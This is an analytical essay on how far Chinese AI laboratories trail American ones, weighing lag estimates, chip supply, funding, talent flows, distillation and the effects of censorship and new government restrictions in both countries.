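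The writer Dan Wang estimates in *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, that the leading American laboratories are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese rivals.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best Chinese open-weight model and best public closed models, on a general index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, on a general index | 4 months |
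| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, by length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, in cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | Best Chinese model tested and best American models, in five fields | 8 months |
| Dan Wang | Leading laboratories, by overall judgment | 6–9 months |

### Is the gap growing?

If censorship slowed China's rate of progress, its lag should grow over time. The evidence is mixed. An older estimate by Epoch AI was three months, slightly less than the current four. But The Decoder reports that Britain's testing institute found the lag of open models had shrunk from between six and ten months at the start of 2025 to between four and seven.

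Mozilla's figures suggest rapid catching up. The length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, while for closed models it doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models currently handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, open models would catch up after

log₂(1.74) / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months.

Few people would bet on a lasting advantage, because a handful of releases can change either trend. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), published in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that the long-run gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, since companies need revenue to pay for the next model. An earlier Interconnects article described open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep learning to do more valuable tasks.

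A small handicap would be hard to see in any of these figures. If Chinese developers made progress 10% more slowly than American ones, they would fall another 1.2 months behind each year, or less than four months in three years. Estimates of the gap for 2026 alone differ by more than that, ranging from three to nine months.

### Rankings of whole countries

The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. That figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Leading models had about 1,500 points at the time, so the gap was around 40 points, which means the American model would win about 56% of votes between the two. Ordinary users rarely ask questions hard enough to separate two good models, so the gap on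 Arena can be tiny even when the gap on difficult software tasks is large.

Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, cite the Stanford Index report as part of the evidence that China seems to be erasing the American lead. Samm Sacks, a policy researcher, told them the gap was "narrow and fragile." According to the Index, China also has more AI papers, patents and industrial robots, while the United States has more top models and more influential patents.

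China does even better in the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by Australia's defense department. For each technology, ASPI calculates each country's share of the most-cited 10% of papers. In its 2025 edition, China ranked first in 66 of 74 technologies and the United States in the other eight. Two decades earlier, the United States had led in nearly all of those ASPI tracked.

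ASPI's ranking measures research, which doesn't always lead to good products. The ranking puts China well ahead in advanced aircraft engines, yet China's new C919 airliner uses engines from a French-American company. Citations can also exaggerate China's lead, because Chinese authors still favor Chinese papers, though less than they used to.

China leads in battery production as well as research. Its factories make more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion cells. Researchers in the United States, Britain and Japan did most of the original scientific work, but Chinese companies have since developed cheaper designs that foreign carmakers buy. This is good evidence that a censoring state can reach the technological frontier and stay there for some years. But a battery company has little to do with politics, so censorship should hinder it less than almost any other business.

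### Customers abroad

A country can also lead by getting people in other countries to use its technology. ChinaFile reports that 22 of the 50 generative AI phone apps with the most monthly users in August 2025 were Chinese, and 19 of those had most of their users outside China. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu were regularly among the ten developers whose models were used most on the OpenRouter service in the second half of 2025.

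Estimates of how many American companies use Chinese models vary widely. Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, said that 80% of the start-ups that approached the firm and used open models used Chinese ones, or perhaps a fifth of all the start-ups that approached it. He was clarifying an earlier statement to *The Economist* that the figure was 80% of all of them. Among the more than 50,000 American businesses whose payments are handled by Ramp, only about 0.1% paid DeepSeek for a subscription. Actual use was probably much higher, because Ramp's figure excludes companies that download the weights for free or rent the model from an American cloud provider.

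Most customers don't seem to mind the censorship. Franzen told ChinaFile that businesses use chatbots to answer questions such as "Where is my order?" and rarely need to discuss Taiwan. They care more about price. CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, announced in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on both cost and performance. By 2026, however, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of CAISI's seven cost tests.

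Foreign customers may still import some of the state's influence. *Guided Intelligence*, a Swedish report, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the political guidance in them. Perplexity succeeded in retraining R1, but a refusal is easier to find and correct than a slanted account that sounds neutral.

Giving models away also suits companies that are short of chips. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it introduced Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computers to serve everyone. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) explains that releasing the weights lets other organizations run the model on their own machines. Moonshot gains users this way but gives up some revenue it could have spent on research. The popularity of Chinese models is therefore partly a result of the chip shortage, and it could fade if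 Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models.

### Chips and money

Chips can account for most or all of the American lead in language models. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Dan Wang likewise puts the American advantage at about seven to one.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that better chips and methods together multiply every developer's effective computing power by ten each year. A developer with a seventh of the computing power of its rival would then be

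ln 7 / ln 10 ≈ 0.85 years

behind, or about ten months. If the yearly multiple were 20, the lag would be about eight months. The measured lag is three to nine months, so Chinese developers are doing as well as we would expect from their chips, or better. National totals are only a rough guide, however, because American companies use much of their capacity to serve customers, and no single laboratory controls all of it.

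Chinese developers might be closer still without censorship, but their shortage of chips is enough to explain why they trail.

American export controls cause much of China's chip shortage, and the Chinese government adds to it by pressing companies to buy domestic chips. Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. China has the advantage in electricity, having added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. Wang used to think China would win in the long run if it solved its chip problem, but had become more doubtful by November 2026, partly because the gap in computing was widening and partly because Chinese entrepreneurs fear the state.

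That fear comes from the government's power over companies as well as its control of speech. The authorities began their campaign against Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, after he criticized financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. They then stopped Alibaba's financial affiliate from selling shares to the public. If founders learned from this to keep quiet and avoid bold projects, censorship by fear may have harmed China in ways that tests of language models would not measure.

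American AI companies also receive far more private investment. The AI Index put the 2025 total at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The difference in total funding is smaller, because these figures leave out most of the Chinese government's spending. Across all fields of research, the two countries spend similar amounts after adjustment for prices, which helps explain why China does so much better in ASPI's broad ranking than at the frontier of AI.

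Abundant chips don't guarantee success. Amazon has far more computing power than Moonshot, yet its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is about three months behind Moonshot's Kimi by Raschka's measure. But the strongest American laboratories keep their best models closed, so the open-weight ranking doesn't include them.

### Population and talent

China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if the two countries produced the same amount of good research, China would produce a quarter as much per person. Total research output matters more in a contest between nations, but to judge the effect of censorship we should compare what each researcher achieves with similar equipment, which no ranking of countries measures.

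India is a partial test of the effect of population size. It has slightly more people than China and a much freer internet, but it has no language model near the frontier and ranks far below China in most of the technologies ASPI tracks. It is also much poorer than China and spends a much smaller share of its income on research. A large population and a fairly open society are evidently not enough without money and good universities.

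Many of the people behind American AI grew up in China. MacroPolo, a former research program at the Paulson Institute, studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among top researchers at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Wang says that Chinese researchers come for higher salaries, more computing power and talented colleagues. Some may also value freedom of speech, but far fewer would probably come to an open society with low salaries and little computing power.

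This flow adds to American research and subtracts from China's, so the achievements of American laboratories partly reflect Chinese schools. However, the flow is weakening. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. James Wang, an American technology investor, told ChinaFile that Chinese entrepreneurs who once wanted to move to the United States had become more eager to build companies at home.

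### Learning from rivals

DeepSeek and Moonshot could build on earlier work on language models. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all such models, in 2017, and Meta released the weights of several early models. Chinese developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. Dan Wang thinks distillation has helped Chinese laboratories stay close.

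Distillation makes the lag a poor measure of how inventive Chinese laboratories are. A laboratory can quickly copy a better model when one is available, so it could stay four months behind for years even if it would progress slowly on its own. If American companies kept their best models for internal use, the lag would probably grow, and we would learn more about how fast Chinese developers can advance independently.

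Chinese laboratories also have original ideas, however. DeepSeek published detailed accounts of how it trained models cheaply, and American developers have adopted some of its methods. Chinese companies that develop AI models have often shared more of their technical work than their American counterparts, despite operating under heavy censorship.

### Other censoring and open countries

Russia and South Korea have economies of roughly the same size at market exchange rates. Russia censors heavily and South Korea censors much less, although Freedom House rates South Korea's internet only partly free, in part because people can go to prison for defamation. South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, and the AI Index ranks the country first for AI patents per person. Russia's Yandex and Sberbank have built language models that work well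 in Russian but aren't close to the most capable models in the world. Another Russian bank, T-Bank, based its model on Alibaba's Qwen.

The comparison between South Korea and Russia favors openness, but South Korea also spends about 5% of its national income on research, while Russia spends only about 1%. Sanctions have also cut Russia off from many chips, and its government said that about 100,000 computer specialists, a tenth of the total, left in 2022. Some left because of repression, and others to avoid fighting in Ukraine or to keep working for foreign clients.

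Iran has faced even harsher sanctions, and its government has repeatedly shut down most of the internet during protests and wars. A shutdown harms engineers much more than a filter that removes political posts, because it stops them from downloading software or reading foreign papers. Iran still ranks among the top five countries in a few of the technologies ASPI tracks. Its scientists evidently publish good work under heavy censorship, but the country has few advanced industries that could use it.

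Taiwan, the leading maker of advanced chips, shares a language and much of its culture with mainland China but has a free press. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, began large-scale production of 14-nanometer chips in late 2019, about four years after Taiwan's TSMC reached a similar stage. The strictest American export controls came later, so they cannot explain the whole gap. But TSMC was founded 13 years before SMIC, and experience matters in chipmaking. Taiwan's government also started the industry in the 1970s, when it was a dictatorship that censored the press.

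Taiwan and South Korea began moving to democracy in 1987. They did much of their technological catching up under censorship and reached the frontier in chips after it eased. Samsung, for example, became the largest maker of memory chips in the early 1990s. This fits the theory that censorship matters less to a country that is copying technology than to one that is leading. It also fits the view that economic growth brings both democracy and better technology. Two countries are too few to tell which explanation is right.

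Much else has changed in China while one party has stayed in power. Bequelin (2026) recalls in *Shooting the Suns* that Mao persecuted scientists and closed universities during the Cultural Revolution. Deng Xiaoping put science at the center of economic policy after 1978, and the economy grew about a hundredfold in four decades. The government kept strict control of the media and academic life throughout, but it stopped treating ordinary scientists as political enemies and let them study abroad. Deng's reforms therefore reduced the kind of repression that most damages science, while also introducing markets and foreign investment.

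Europe's record is a reason not to overstate the technological benefits of free expression. Most European countries protect speech well, and European companies can buy the best American chips, but the continent's leading developer of language models, the French company Mistral, trails the best Chinese laboratories.

### New restrictions in both countries

Both governments have recently made it harder for researchers to move and share their work. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. According to *The Information*, some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country. Manus had moved to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta.

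China's limits on researchers' travel may keep valuable people and secrets in the country, but they also stop researchers from learning unwritten know-how in person. They could also make talented students abroad less willing to return. China used to benefit from letting its scientists travel freely while it censored political speech, and it is now giving up some of that benefit.

The United States has weakened several of its own advantages. In 2025 the Trump administration canceled or froze thousands of research grants and proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, a major funder of basic research, by more than half. Congress rejected most of that cut. Some of the canceled grants supported research on misinformation or diversity. Ending a study because officials dislike its subject is much closer to censorship than ending it to save money.

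In September 2025 the administration also introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The number of new international students at American universities fell by 17% that autumn. The AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017. Declines like these may take a decade to affect technology, because today's students will do most of their important work later.

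The American government has also begun to control the release of AI models. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, described these controls as a licensing system in practice. Officials justify them on security grounds, and people can criticize them publicly, but the controls delay access to research tools, much as China's reviews of chatbots do. According to Mozilla, the government also debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

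The same government now publishes less about Chinese censorship. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, asked why CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The center had also lost one leader after four days and another after three months. Outside researchers can still test the models, but few have CAISI's resources.
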